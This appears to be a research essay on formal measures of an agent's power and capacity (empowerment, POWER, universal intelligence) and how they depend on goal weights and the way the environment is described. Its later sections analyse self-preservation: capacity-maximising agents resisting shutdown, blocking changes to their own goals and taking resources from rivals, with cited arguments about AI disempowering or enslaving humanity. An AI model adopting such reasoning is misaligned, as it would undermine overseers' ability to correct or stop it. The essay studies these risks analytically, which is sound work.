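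The condition for a tie is also very strict. If four boxes each hold 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions and 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, of which only 31 are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that no-free-lunch theorems do not exist for functions defined on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. General skill is therefore a meaningful concept in practice, but only because the problems that come up have some structure, and a measure of skill has to assume something about that structure.

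### Preparing for the worst goal

A designer who does not want to weight goals can instead consider how badly an agent might do in the worst case. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a worst-case result for skill discovery, in which an agent learns distinguishable behaviours without rewards.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. The average of these shares over the learned skills is the agent's starting point. Given a reward function, the agent moves from there to a new pattern of visits. They add the agent's regret, which is the reward it still misses, to a penalty in bits for how far it moves. They prove that the starting point from skill discovery makes this total as small as possible for the worst reward function.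 The total then equals the mutual information that skill discovery maximises.

Suppose an agent can spend all its time in either of two places. If it starts with half its time in each, moving entirely to either place takes 1 bit. If it starts with 90% of its time in one place, moving entirely there takes only 0.15 bits, but moving entirely to the other takes 3.3. When the goal is unknown, an even start therefore minimises the number of bits needed in the worst case.

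This guarantee needs no goal distribution, and it connects an information measure defined without goals to success at goals. But it assumes that the agent can change its pattern of visits directly and exactly, without exploring or collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a somewhat unrealistic model of learning.

The skills also cover few goals. Each one is optimal for some reward function, but in most environments there are at most as many distinct skills as states. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions can have up to about a million policies that might be optimal, and skill discovery will find no more than 10 of them. An agent that only picks its best learned skill will therefore do worse than it could on many goals. The theorem supports using the skills only as a starting point for further learning.

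The theorem also does not rank situations. By the same calculation, the agent may have to change by up to 0.415 bits to reach its best lottery in room A and by up to 0.208 bits in room B. These values equal the rooms' empowerment. A higher value here means that the agent may have to change more, so it is no reason to prefer room A.

A designer can also compare the rooms directly by worst-case regret. This avoids choosing weights, but the designer has to choose a benchmark, and the ranking depends on that choice. If the benchmark is a free choice of any outcome, an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 loses at most 2/3 in room A and at most 1/2 in room B, so B ranks higher. If the benchmark is being in the other room, the agent loses at most 1/6 in either room, so the rooms tie.

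### Accepting the gaps

One response is to use an incomplete ranking, which leaves pairs like the two rooms unranked but still allows some useful comparisons. Ranking by inclusion usually places survival above destruction, because a surviving agent can also do nothing. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may come close to satisfying interiority, but grants that this takes a fair amount of idealisation.

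This is a sensible position for someone who wants to predict behaviour, since they can predict where the ranking applies and otherwise wait for more evidence. It is less satisfactory for an optimisation target, because an agent at the doors of the two rooms has to enter one of them. The agent therefore needs a further rule, and that rule will suit some goals better than others.

### Choosing the goal distribution openly

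Another response is to state a probability distribution over goals and defend it. Gallow does this for an imaginary agent, Sia, and also proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. Predicting which act an agent will probably choose therefore requires probabilities over desires, not just a count of the desires on each side.

For agents that people build, evidence about training can help establish how probable each goal is. Tarsney and Thorstad both conclude that at least some predictions of power-seeking require information about how the agent got its goals, and the two-room example strongly supports this. But when a designer sets an optimisation target, there may be no fact about which goals will come up, in which case the weights on the goals express a view about which goals matter.

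Even after fixing the distribution of goals, we must choose whether to rank options by their average value across agents or by how many agents prefer them. Suppose 60% of possible agents mildly dislike one outcome, giving it a utility of 0.5 and every other outcome 1, while the remaining 40% want only a single outcome. Most agents choose room A, but average optimal value is higher in room B (0.75 versus 0.733) because the minority has more to gain there. Turner and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare the probability that an action is optimal to a median, and POWER to a mean.

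Averages also depend on how the designer scales each utility function. If the mild dislike becomes a utility of 0 instead of 0.5, none of those agents' choices change, but room A then has the higher average, 0.733 to 0.70. So the agents' behaviour alone cannot determine the average. Votes do not depend on scale, but majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equally likely goals rank three situations as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X.

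### Near-absolute power

Tarsney suggests that the gaps matter less when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If we add a room C where the agent has this power, every expected utility maximiser will find C at least as good as A or B, and every measure in the table will rank it at least as high as both.

Agents may also take risks to reach room C. Suppose an agent in room B can try for room C, but is certain to get its worst outcome if the attempt fails. An agent that wants one outcome will accept up to a 1/2 chance of failure, and one that dreads one outcome will accept up to 1/6. Every agent that is not indifferent will accept some risk, because room B lies in the interior of room C. Room A does not lie in the interior, since an agent there can already rule out one outcome completely. An agent in room A that dreads only one outcome therefore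 has nothing to gain from room C and will accept no risk.

Real agents could at best approach absolute power. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. That is true, but it does not make the ranking complete. Suppose room D gives the agent's chosen outcome a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. An agent that dreads one outcome has an expected utility of 0.99 in room D and 1 in room A, so it chooses A. If most random agents are like this, most will turn down near-absolute power.

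However, with utilities between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses room D over room A loses at most 0.01 and may gain as much as 0.64. A designer who knew nothing about the future goal would have good reason to choose D, even though no theorem guarantees that most agents would choose it.

How often this helps depends on the world the agent is in. Tarsney notes that if AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals come nowhere near absolute power and seeking it is risky and takes many resources, convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do. The measures therefore match most closely for situations in which one agent controls nearly everything, and differ on many of the more modest choices that an agent would face first.

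## How the measures depend on the description of the environment

A designer who has chosen a measure and a goal distribution still needs a model of the world to calculate anything. The model has to specify where the agent ends, what it can do and sense, which situations count as different, how far ahead to look and how everyone else will behave. A measure that gives more weight to simple goals or environments also requires a language for describing them. Changing any of these inputs can reverse a ranking.

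### A hall and a booth

Suppose a robot will be placed in one of two rooms. The hall is two metres long, and the designer has divided it into eight zones, any of which the robot can reach in one step. The booth is too small to move in but has four lights, each with its own switch. In one step, the robot can press one switch or do nothing. Its sensors report its position and which lights are on. The result of each action is certain, so the room with more distinguishable results gives the robot more empowerment.

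| Description | Results in hall | Results in booth | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 8 | 5 | hall |
| One step ahead, switches count as part of the robot | 8 | 16 | booth |
| Four steps ahead | 8 | 16 | booth |
| Four steps, robot cannot see the lights | 8 | 1 | hall |
| Four steps, robot has no arm to press switches | 8 | 1 | hall |
| Four steps, position recorded to the centimetre | 200 | 16 | hall |
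| Four steps, a guard turns off every light | 8 | 1 | hall |

The boundary between the robot and its environment determines what counts as one action. Suppose a robot operates a panel of four on/off switches. If the robot ends at its gripper, one action is at most one press, so a single step can produce only five of the panel's 16 patterns, although four steps are enough to reach them all. If the switches are part of the robot, one action sets the whole panel.

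If the designer weights goals by simplicity, which room ranks higher can depend on the language used to describe the goals. Suppose the designer gives a goal that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2^(−L), and ranks each room by the total weight of the goals the robot can attain only there. In a language that needs 4 bits to name a zone and 8 to name a light pattern, the hall scores 8/16 = 0.5 and the booth 16/256 ≈ 0.06. In a language that needs 8 bits for a zone and 5 for a pattern, the hall scores 8/256 ≈ 0.03 and the booth 16/32 = 0.5.

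Empowerment can fail to distinguish between states when the horizon is very short or very long. Salge and colleagues note that an agent looking one step ahead has the same empowerment on an open field as in a room whose walls are just beyond its next step. An agent looking 100 steps ahead in their 10 × 10 maze can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer any cell. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where empowerment keeps changing between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles as the horizon grows. POWER requires a discount rate instead of a fixed horizon.

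The model also includes a forecast of other agents' behaviour. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the empowerment of a person who shares a building with a robot, they first average over what the robot might do, so changing the robot's policy changes the person's empowerment even if the person and the building stay the same. The forecast may also become inaccurate once an agent acts on it. For example, a guard who has never touched the lights might start turning them off if the robot flashes them all night.

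### Twenty lights

If the robot also has a panel of twenty on-off lights that it can set in one step, it can make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patterns, so the panel gives it 20 bits of empowerment. A machine that could build any one of a million different things, from a footbridge to a hospital, would give it only 19.9 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore choose the panel over the machine.

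As with the prisoner's typewriter, the number of bits depends on the sensor. A sensor that reports only how many lights are on has 21 possible readings, which gives 4.4 bits, while one that reports only whether the panel is dark gives 1 bit. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

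Measures that count options or average over goals have a similar problem when a designer splits one state into duplicates. Suppose an agent can go to a console with an off button, or to a room from which it can reach two permanent outcomes. With independent uniform rewards, the console has a POWER of ½ and the room has ⅔. Now suppose the console has three identical off buttons, and the model records which one the agent presses. The console then has three permanent outcomes and a POWER of ¾, so it ranks above the room even though nobody cares which button the agent presses.

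The duplicates raise POWER only because the agent can choose among them. If the agent ended up in one at random, the console's POWER would still be ½. The calculation also assumes that each duplicate has an independent reward, so it does not apply if the three ways of being off are equally good under every goal.

Dividing states arbitrarily can make identical places look different. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2, while the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent therefore appears to have no empowerment at 1.0 and 1 bit at 1.5, and if it maximised this measure it would move to a rounding boundary. The difference in empowerment would be real if the agent's own sensor rounded this way, but here it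 comes entirely from the designer's rounding.

### What the agent's design settles

Some of this dependence is harmless. A train's measured speed depends on whether the observer is on the platform or on another train, but a simple rule converts one figure into the other. Similarly, a robot's measured capacity should change if it cannot see the lights or shares the booth with a guard, because its situation is different. Recording the hall in centimetres, however, changes neither the robot nor the room. Both descriptions of the hall are accurate, but they produce different rankings, and no conversion rule makes those rankings agree.

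In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that there is usually much less freedom in how to describe the environment than there seems to be. A trained agent receives observations in a definite format, such as Pac-Man screens, and outputs actions in another, such as numbers from 1 to 10. These formats and the way the world responds to the actions fix the Markov decision process. Most reward functions would favour dying at once if the "game over" screen were five googolplex different states, but Turner replies that whether it is so many states is a factual question about the agent's inputs, and that it is not.

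This is a good answer to someone who redraws the model of an existing agent. The same essay appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where a reader called Adam objected that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of formats. A designer could give Pac-Man three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then no longer keep more options open. Turner replied that anyone making a prediction can apply the theory to each format that developers might use. Turner also thought it plausible, without claiming it, that the choice would make little difference in practice.

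That is probably enough for prediction. But a designer who makes POWER the target is choosing the formats, and the choice affects what the agent will do. Turner's argument is progress because it turns a vague question about the right model into an engineering decision, but the designer still needs a basis for making that decision.

Recording everything in the state is also a choice that affects the measures. Another reader, Ofer, imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, different histories never lead to the same state. A student with two possible actions can then always reach two new states after one step, four after two steps and eight after three, so with independent rewards POWER is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues found the same problem with empowerment, which becomes equal in all states if the agent can sense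 every action it has ever taken.

Turner accepted the calculation but thought the log unrealistic because, unlike a security camera, it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. Turner also expected people to give agents goals that mostly ignore such logs. Ofer replied that a very detailed description of a world like ours might contain a log anyway. If the world's laws are deterministic and reversible, the agent's past actions could usually be worked out from the world's complete present state. On either view, the ranking is useful only if the model or the goals leave out most of the detail.

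### A language in which doing nothing is intelligent

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that simulates it, so the score depends on the programming language. A translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so description lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, changing the language therefore changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

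One of their constructions gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, where an agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it starts with action A and 0 forever if it starts with action B. A policy that starts with A and then does nothing scores more than 0.999, while one that starts with B scores less than 0.001, however well it would do in every other environment.

A more elaborate construction misleads the agent itself. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under these weights, so in its own language it has the highest possible universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, and build a language that makes AIXI follow it:

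1. The language gives nearly all the weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates.
2. While the agent obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so no observation counts against the threat.
3. Deviating can pay only if the threat is false, and the agent gives that a probability of about ε, a number Leike and Hutter can make as small as they like.
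4. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects to get a reward of more than ε by doing so.

This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another language. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In a game that rewards correct guesses about a sequence of bits, AIXI may keep following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, although tossing a coin would get half right.

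Requiring short translators to and from a standard language would not necessarily exclude such languages. With ε at 0.001, running the standard language's programs in the biased language takes at most 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the favoured policy is easy to describe. The designer would also have to choose the standard language, and Leike and Hutter report the failure of a serious attempt to derive a natural one from how easily machines simulate one another.

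These languages are contrived, and ordinary programming languages may give largely similar scores to ordinary agents. The threat also works only because the agent never tests it. If no mistake is permanent and the agent gives enough weight to the distant future, it will eventually learn to act as well as possible under any of these languages. But the formula itself does not exclude the absurd scores, so the choice of language is part of the definition of intelligence.

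### Where the agent ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, each of these four conditions requires the observer to make a further choice.

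The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Jiang showed that even an agent's optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies. Goals are also hard to pin down, since one can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Even adaptation depends on the description. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

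Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and give no formal proof or rule for choosing a frame. They call the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong, because treating a chess program as trying to win predicts its moves much better than treating it as trying to warm the room. But predictive success helps a designer less when they are still deciding what to build. If an agent controls a warehouse full of machines, the designer can count the machines as part of the agent or as part of its environment, and the agent's measured capacity may differ greatly depending on that choice.

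The problem gets harder when the agent can move the boundary itself. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it may be able to alter its own sensors and actions. According to Klyubin and colleagues, an agent can increase its empowerment by going where its actions have clearer effects or by modifying its sensors and actuators. In one of their experiments, the agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, which limited its empowerment to 4 bits. When the agent could jump far enough, four actions were sufficient to reach that limit from all six starting places they tested. After that, only a better sensor could increase its empowerment.

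An agent can also raise its score by recording its own actions in a notebook, because Klyubin and colleagues allow the later sensor reading to include the agent's memory. An agent that writes down which of four possible actions it takes gains 2 bits per step. After ten steps it has 20 bits, as many as the panel of twenty lights provides, even if its actions affect nothing except the notebook. The formula does not specify whether to use the agent's present sensors or the ones it will have later. If the calculation uses the later sensors, acquiring the notebook greatly raises the score. If it always uses the present ones, the notebook adds nothing, but neither does a better camera that would show the agent what its actions really do.

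Turner's argument is also weaker for such an agent, because the agent's design fixes the model only while the design stays the same. Ofer asked Turner how the model should work when the computer running the agent is down. The usual shutdown state, where every action has the same result, is a convenient convention, but a computer that is off doesn't choose actions.

### Merging, weighting and borrowing categories

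One repair is to merge two states if the agent observes the same thing in both and each action leads to the same later observations from both. Klyubin and colleagues already suggest something similar for actions, treating those with the same effect on the sensor as a single action. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) supports the general idea by proving that, under certain mathematical conditions, one can simplify the dynamics of the world without changing the agent's internal process.

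Merging combines the outcomes of the three off buttons if the agent cannot tell afterwards which one it pressed. It does not combine any patterns of the twenty lights, because the robot can tell them all apart. Merging also requires the right observations. If states are compared only by their behaviour, all permanent outcomes are alike because nothing further happens in any of them, so merging would combine a finished hospital with a heap of rubble. States that are almost alike remain separate unless the designer sets a tolerance, which is another choice about how finely to describe the environment.

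Weighting goals by simplicity handles the lights better. Suppose it takes c bits to say "make the panel show" and another 20 to name the pattern. Each pattern then has a weight of 2^(−(c+20)), and all 1,048,576 of them together have a weight of 2^(−c), so the whole panel counts for no more than a single goal that takes c bits to describe. But the designer has to assume that simple goals are the most likely to come up or matter the most. Also, c depends on the language used to describe goals, so a language with a very short word for the panel could make it count for more than hospitals and bridges.

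Ofer hoped that a preference for simple goals would also solve the problem with the log, since most simple goals would ignore it. Turner was less sure, because some simple goals depend on the log, such as "have a log that begins with these three actions". Whether the preference solves the problem for logs therefore depends on how many such goals there are and how much weight they get.

The designer can instead take the categories from human concepts. People have words for bridges and hospitals but not for individual patterns of lights, so most of the panel's patterns would merge into "some lights on". This is probably the most practical way to avoid absurd rankings, but it assumes that the goals that come up will fit existing concepts and that the agent can learn those concepts accurately. The right categories also depend on context. If a ship's crew can see the panel, each pattern could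 be a different message, and someone's life might depend on the difference between two of them.

Adam suggested balancing simplicity against performance. Too few states make an agent play badly, while too many make the model unusable, and models near a reasonable compromise may give mostly the same results for power. This works well when the agent has a task. For example, the designer of a Pac-Man player can merge some states and see whether it loses more games. A designer whose agent has no goal except capacity cannot run the same check, because the score changes with the description.

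## What an agent does when it maximises its own capacity

Even if a designer has chosen a model, a list of goals and a measure, so that the agent can calculate its capacity in any situation, the agent may still behave badly, because using capacity usually means giving some of it up. Money spent on a house can't buy a boat, and a traveller who boards the train to Oslo can no longer choose Rome. An agent that maximises only its capacity therefore has a reason to keep the money and not board the train.

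### Always better to wait

In one example, an agent collects permanent outcomes to choose from. It has 1 after one step, 3 after two, 7 after three, and 2ᵗ − 1 after t. When it stops collecting, it learns the reward of each outcome and takes the best. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average reward for stopping at step t is 1 − 2^(−t), which is 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2 and 0.875 at step 3. Stopping one step later always gives a higher average, but never stopping gives 0, so there is no best plan. An agent that waits whenever waiting would improve the result will never stop.

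An agent that cares about the outcome can still choose when to stop. If it accepts a result within 0.001 of the limit, it can stop at step 10. Discounting also gives it a stopping point. If each step multiplies the payoff by 0.9, the best time to stop is step 3, and if the factor is 0.99, it is step 6.

Discounting does not make the agent commit to an outcome if capacity is its final goal. Suppose its reward at each step is the average value of the best outcome open to it. Committing to one outcome permanently fixes this reward at 0.5, while collecting keeps raising it. The agent's best plan is therefore never to commit, whatever the discount rate.

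Economists met the first of these problems in the theory of saving. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) discusses what Tjalling Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In it, a planner gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live, and the population grows exponentially. Waiting always allows more people to share in spending the savings, so the planner keeps postponing the splurge and in the limit saves everything. Weighting by a population that grows 1% a year has the same effect as discounting the average person's welfare at −1% a year, and Koopmans found that zero is the lowest discount rate for which a best plan exists. If the world has a fixed end date, a best plan exists and uses up all the capital by that date.

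Shiell's solution is to forbid any plan in which consumption per person ever falls. This rules out a splurge, because consumption falls afterwards, so there is no longer any reason to save for one. The rule works for an economy because its people are always consuming something, but an agent that values only capacity never has to consume anything. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that people could get trapped in endless saving, and thinks the real problem is that people who care about the future as much as the present can't work out how much to save unless they can foresee the end of the world. A designer who gives an agent no deadline has much the same problem.

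The procrastination paradox looks similar but has a different cause. In an endless line of agents, each can press a button, and each gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent does so. Every agent reasons that a later one will press the button, so none does. Good plans exist here, since pressing the button at any step secures the full utility. The mistake is that each agent trusts the next one's reasoning, which depends on trusting the one after that, and no agent intends to press it. The paradox matters for AI systems that design their own successors. *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how such systems can reason reliably about their future versions. An agent that saves its resources for a later version of itself could make the same mistake.

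The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised the picture of the future that he thinks Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals suggests, in which an agent first builds up its abilities and then uses them to get what it values. An agent that wanted paperclips, for example, would collect galaxies for a very long time before making any. Ngo suggests that people acquire new values while they accumulate, much as a growing company gives new employees some influence over its culture. A capacity-maximiser that did the same might eventually find something to use its capacity for. One reader objected that the founders of a small charity would not want it to become a corporation devoted to profit, and would prevent this if they could do so without giving anything up. A capacity-maximiser has a similar reason to prevent itself from acquiring new goals, because they might lead it to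 use up the capacity it has accumulated.

### A goal that arrives on a known date

Postponement is no longer a problem if the agent knows when it will be given a goal and what distribution the goal will be drawn from. If the goal arrives at step 5, the collecting agent will have 31 outcomes to choose from. It will choose the one that best serves the goal, and that outcome will be worth about 0.97 on average.

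In general, the agent can plan backwards from the date:

1. For each situation it might be in on that date, it calculates the optimal value of every possible goal.
2. It averages these values over the goal distribution, which gives one number for each situation.
3. It treats that number as a final reward and plans as it would in any Markov decision process.

An agent that maximises its expected capacity on a fixed date is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so it has no reason to abandon its plan unless it learns something new. Capacity has to be measured as average optimal value, because an agent that maximised its expected empowerment instead would sometimes accept gambles that lower its expected success, though it would also keep to its plans.

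The agent may also not know when its goal will arrive. If the chance of arrival is the same every year until the goal arrives, the chance that it does not arrive in a given year plays the same role as γ in discounting. Suppose an apprentice can achieve 30% of possible goals during a five-year apprenticeship and 80% afterwards, while someone who never starts one can achieve 60%. If the goal has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the apprentice's expected success rate is 69%, so the apprenticeship is worth taking. At a 20% chance, the rate falls to 46%, and it is better to refuse.

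This is a good result, but it loses much of what made the proposal distinctive. Capacity is again a means, and the final goal is to succeed at whatever task arrives. The designer has to supply the goal distribution and the deadline, and make sure the agent switches to the new goal when it comes. The designer also has to prevent the agent from influencing which goal it gets, because an agent that can persuade its owner to ask only that it stand still will succeed every time.

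### A narrow passage and a moving date

When there is no deadline, a designer may measure an agent's capacity over a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, a robot might be in a room of 3 × 3 cells, with a corridor three cells long and one cell wide leading from the middle of one wall to a much larger hall. At each step, the robot can move one cell or stay where it is. It moves to a neighbouring cell only if it could reach more cells from there, within that fixed number of steps, than from its current cell.

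| Steps counted | Centre of room | Doorway | Corridor, 1st cell | 2nd cell | 3rd cell | Hall entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 29 |

The robot stays in the centre of the room if it counts two steps, stops in the doorway if it counts three, and goes through to the hall if it counts four.

A robot that plans its whole route may cross the corridor even if the empowerment measure covers only two steps. Suppose the robot maximises the discounted sum of its 2-step empowerment over time. At γ = 0.9, it crosses because the extra freedom in the hall outweighs the few steps spent in the corridor. At γ = 0.8, it stays in the room. The designer therefore has to choose both how many steps the measure covers and how far ahead the robot plans.

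An agent can keep abandoning its own plans if its target date moves forward with it. Suppose an agent always wants to have as many tools as possible three years from now. It starts with one tonne of steel and can double its stock each year by trading, or spend a year turning its steel into tools, one for each tonne. At first it plans to trade for two years and make four tools in the third. A year later, its target date has also moved a year, so it now plans to trade for two more years and make eight. It will keep revising the plan and never make any tools, whereas with a fixed date it would have made four.

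An agent that foresees this can try to bind itself. *Rational procrastination* describes a professor who keeps playing the computer game Farmville instead of making a phone call. He could bet a colleague that he will call by 4 pm, then keep playing until the prospect of losing the bet makes the call worthwhile. Similarly, the agent could sign a contract to deliver four tools in the third year. But when that year comes, the contract will be an obstacle to making more tools later, so the agent will have a reason to look for a way out.

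### Choosing when the ranking has gaps

An incomplete ranking causes a different kind of inconsistency. Tarsney notes that an expected-utility maximiser chooses by a fixed ranking of situations, regardless of its past choices. An agent whose ranking has gaps needs an extra rule.

One natural rule is to accept any swap unless the new situation ranks lower than the present one. Suppose the agent starts in Tarsney's room A, where it can rule out one of four outcomes. It accepts a swap for room B, where it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, because neither room ranks above the other. It is then offered a faulty copy of room A, where one time in ten the agent's choice has no effect and the selection is random. Neither the copy nor room B ranks above the other, because the copy is better for avoiding one outcome and worse for getting one. The agent accepts again and is now in a room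 that is worse than room A for every goal.

The agent can avoid this by refusing anything that ranks below a situation it gave up earlier. Its choices then depend on its history as well as on what is available. It could instead stay where it is unless the new situation ranks higher. That also avoids the problem, but an agent that starts in room A or room B will stay there, so its starting point determines which room it ends up in, rather than its capacity in each.

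Some gaps in an agent's preferences may be useful. Clark notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately building agents with incomplete preferences to keep them from resisting shutdown. The idea is that an agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would not give anything up to delay it. The gaps in a ranking by capacity don't provide this protection, because such a ranking usually places staying on above shutting down.

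### A force towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to produce intelligent behaviour by making simulated objects move towards places with more possible futures. They added an invented force to the ordinary physics of each object:

force = strength × slope of S(x, τ)

S is the entropy of all the paths the system might take from its present state x over the next τ seconds. It is high when there are many possible paths and none is much more likely than the others. The force pushes the system in whichever direction S rises fastest. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes a simpler version that counts paths. If a fork leads to three paths on the left and one on the right, the system goes left three times in four.

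In the first of four simulations, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a box. In the second, it moved a cart so that a hanging pole swung up and stayed upright. The third was a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc, but it knocked another small disc into the tube and freed the first. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled the two ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and its time horizon, τ, was long enough. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle.

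Critics doubted that the formula explains these results. Consider a walker that moves left or right at random along a row of five cells. If it bounces off the walls, and a bounce counts as staying put, it has four equally likely two-step paths from every cell. The path entropy is 2 bits everywhere, so it has no slope and produces no force. If paths that hit a wall do not count, the walker has four paths from the middle cell and two from an end cell, and the force pushes it towards the middle.

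Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, proves the general version of the first case. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties at each step, and with this kind of random noise, each uncertainty depends only on the noise's strength. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the force is zero. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, which would produce a force. But Kappen argues that the walls would then explain the behaviour, and points out that objects in the paper's examples bounce off them. Kappen allows that the argument may not apply to the tool and string puzzles if the calculation leaves out some of the moving parts. Kappen's proof is short and convincing, so something other than the general principle probably explains the behaviour of the particle and the pole.

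Kappen's formula also shows that maximising path diversity pushes a system towards places where the noise is stronger, so a boat steered this way would head for rough water. Empowerment avoids this problem because noise lowers it and it counts only the differences that the agent's actions make.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, objects that Canessa's own simpler model had contained the main relations a decade earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that the physics was made up, since real particles do not look ahead. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replies that physicists often learn something by asking how a system would behave under a different law. This is a fair defence, and the objection matters even less to a designer, who can program an agent to follow an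 invented law. But Ball agrees with the critics about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, and found little evidence for its claims, including the claim that the software could make money trading stocks without being told to.

### Rivals

The two discs in the string puzzle helped each other although each followed its own force. Wissner-Gross and Freer had chosen the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. The result shows that agents seeking only their own future options can cooperate when neither can do as well without the other. It gives no reason to expect them to share in other cases. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest seeing such agents as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for resources. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* contrasts the theory, in which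 intelligence follows from the attempt to control the future, with the usual science-fiction story, in which machines become intelligent and then try to take over.

Suppose one agent has nine permanent outcomes to choose from and another has two, and the first can take one of the second's. With independent uniform rewards, this raises the first agent's POWER by 0.009 and lowers the second's by 0.167. An agent that maximises only its own capacity will take the outcome if doing so doesn't reduce its capacity in some other way, even though the other agent loses 18 times as much as it gains. An agent with an ordinary goal would want the tenth outcome only if it was better than the nine it already had, which happens one time in ten. Making capacity the final goal therefore increases rivalry, because the agent values every extra option, even one it will never use.

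Diminishing returns make the agent cautious. If it can already achieve nine outcomes, and a failed attempt at a tenth would destroy it and leave it with only one, it will make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below about 2%. It may also prefer to trade with other agents if they can provide options it could not produce alone. Both reasons for restraint weaken as the agent grows stronger, because it is less likely to lose a fight and needs partners less.

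Tarsney describes several reasons why a superhuman AI that values power might be catastrophic. Its success could leave humanity powerless. It might use its power to achieve a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten its power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the overall argument deserves. An agent that wants only capacity has no further goal, such as making paperclips, but the other two reasons still apply.

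### Shutdown

Shutdown normally reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, because none of its actions has any effect afterwards. Gallow and Clark draw different conclusions about whether agents with other final goals will tend to resist shutdown. If an agent's final goal is capacity, we don't need to average over possible goals to predict whether it would resist, because shutdown removes what it values.

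A capacity-maximiser also never finishes its task, so it always has a reason to stay on, whereas a robot built to fetch coffee may have none once it has done so. The capacity-maximiser may still welcome a temporary shutdown if engineers will switch it back on with better hardware and it measures its capacity a year ahead. If it looks only a few minutes ahead, it will resist.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that even agents built to maximise reward seek power for its own sake. They start from AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. They add a penalty for the gap between Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour and the optimal policy, and show that this penalty also appears in a formula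 for estimated empowerment:

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between self-prediction and optimal policy

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that improving at the task also means maximising empowerment, and that an agent can therefore seek power out of an intrinsic drive as well as because power helps it get reward.

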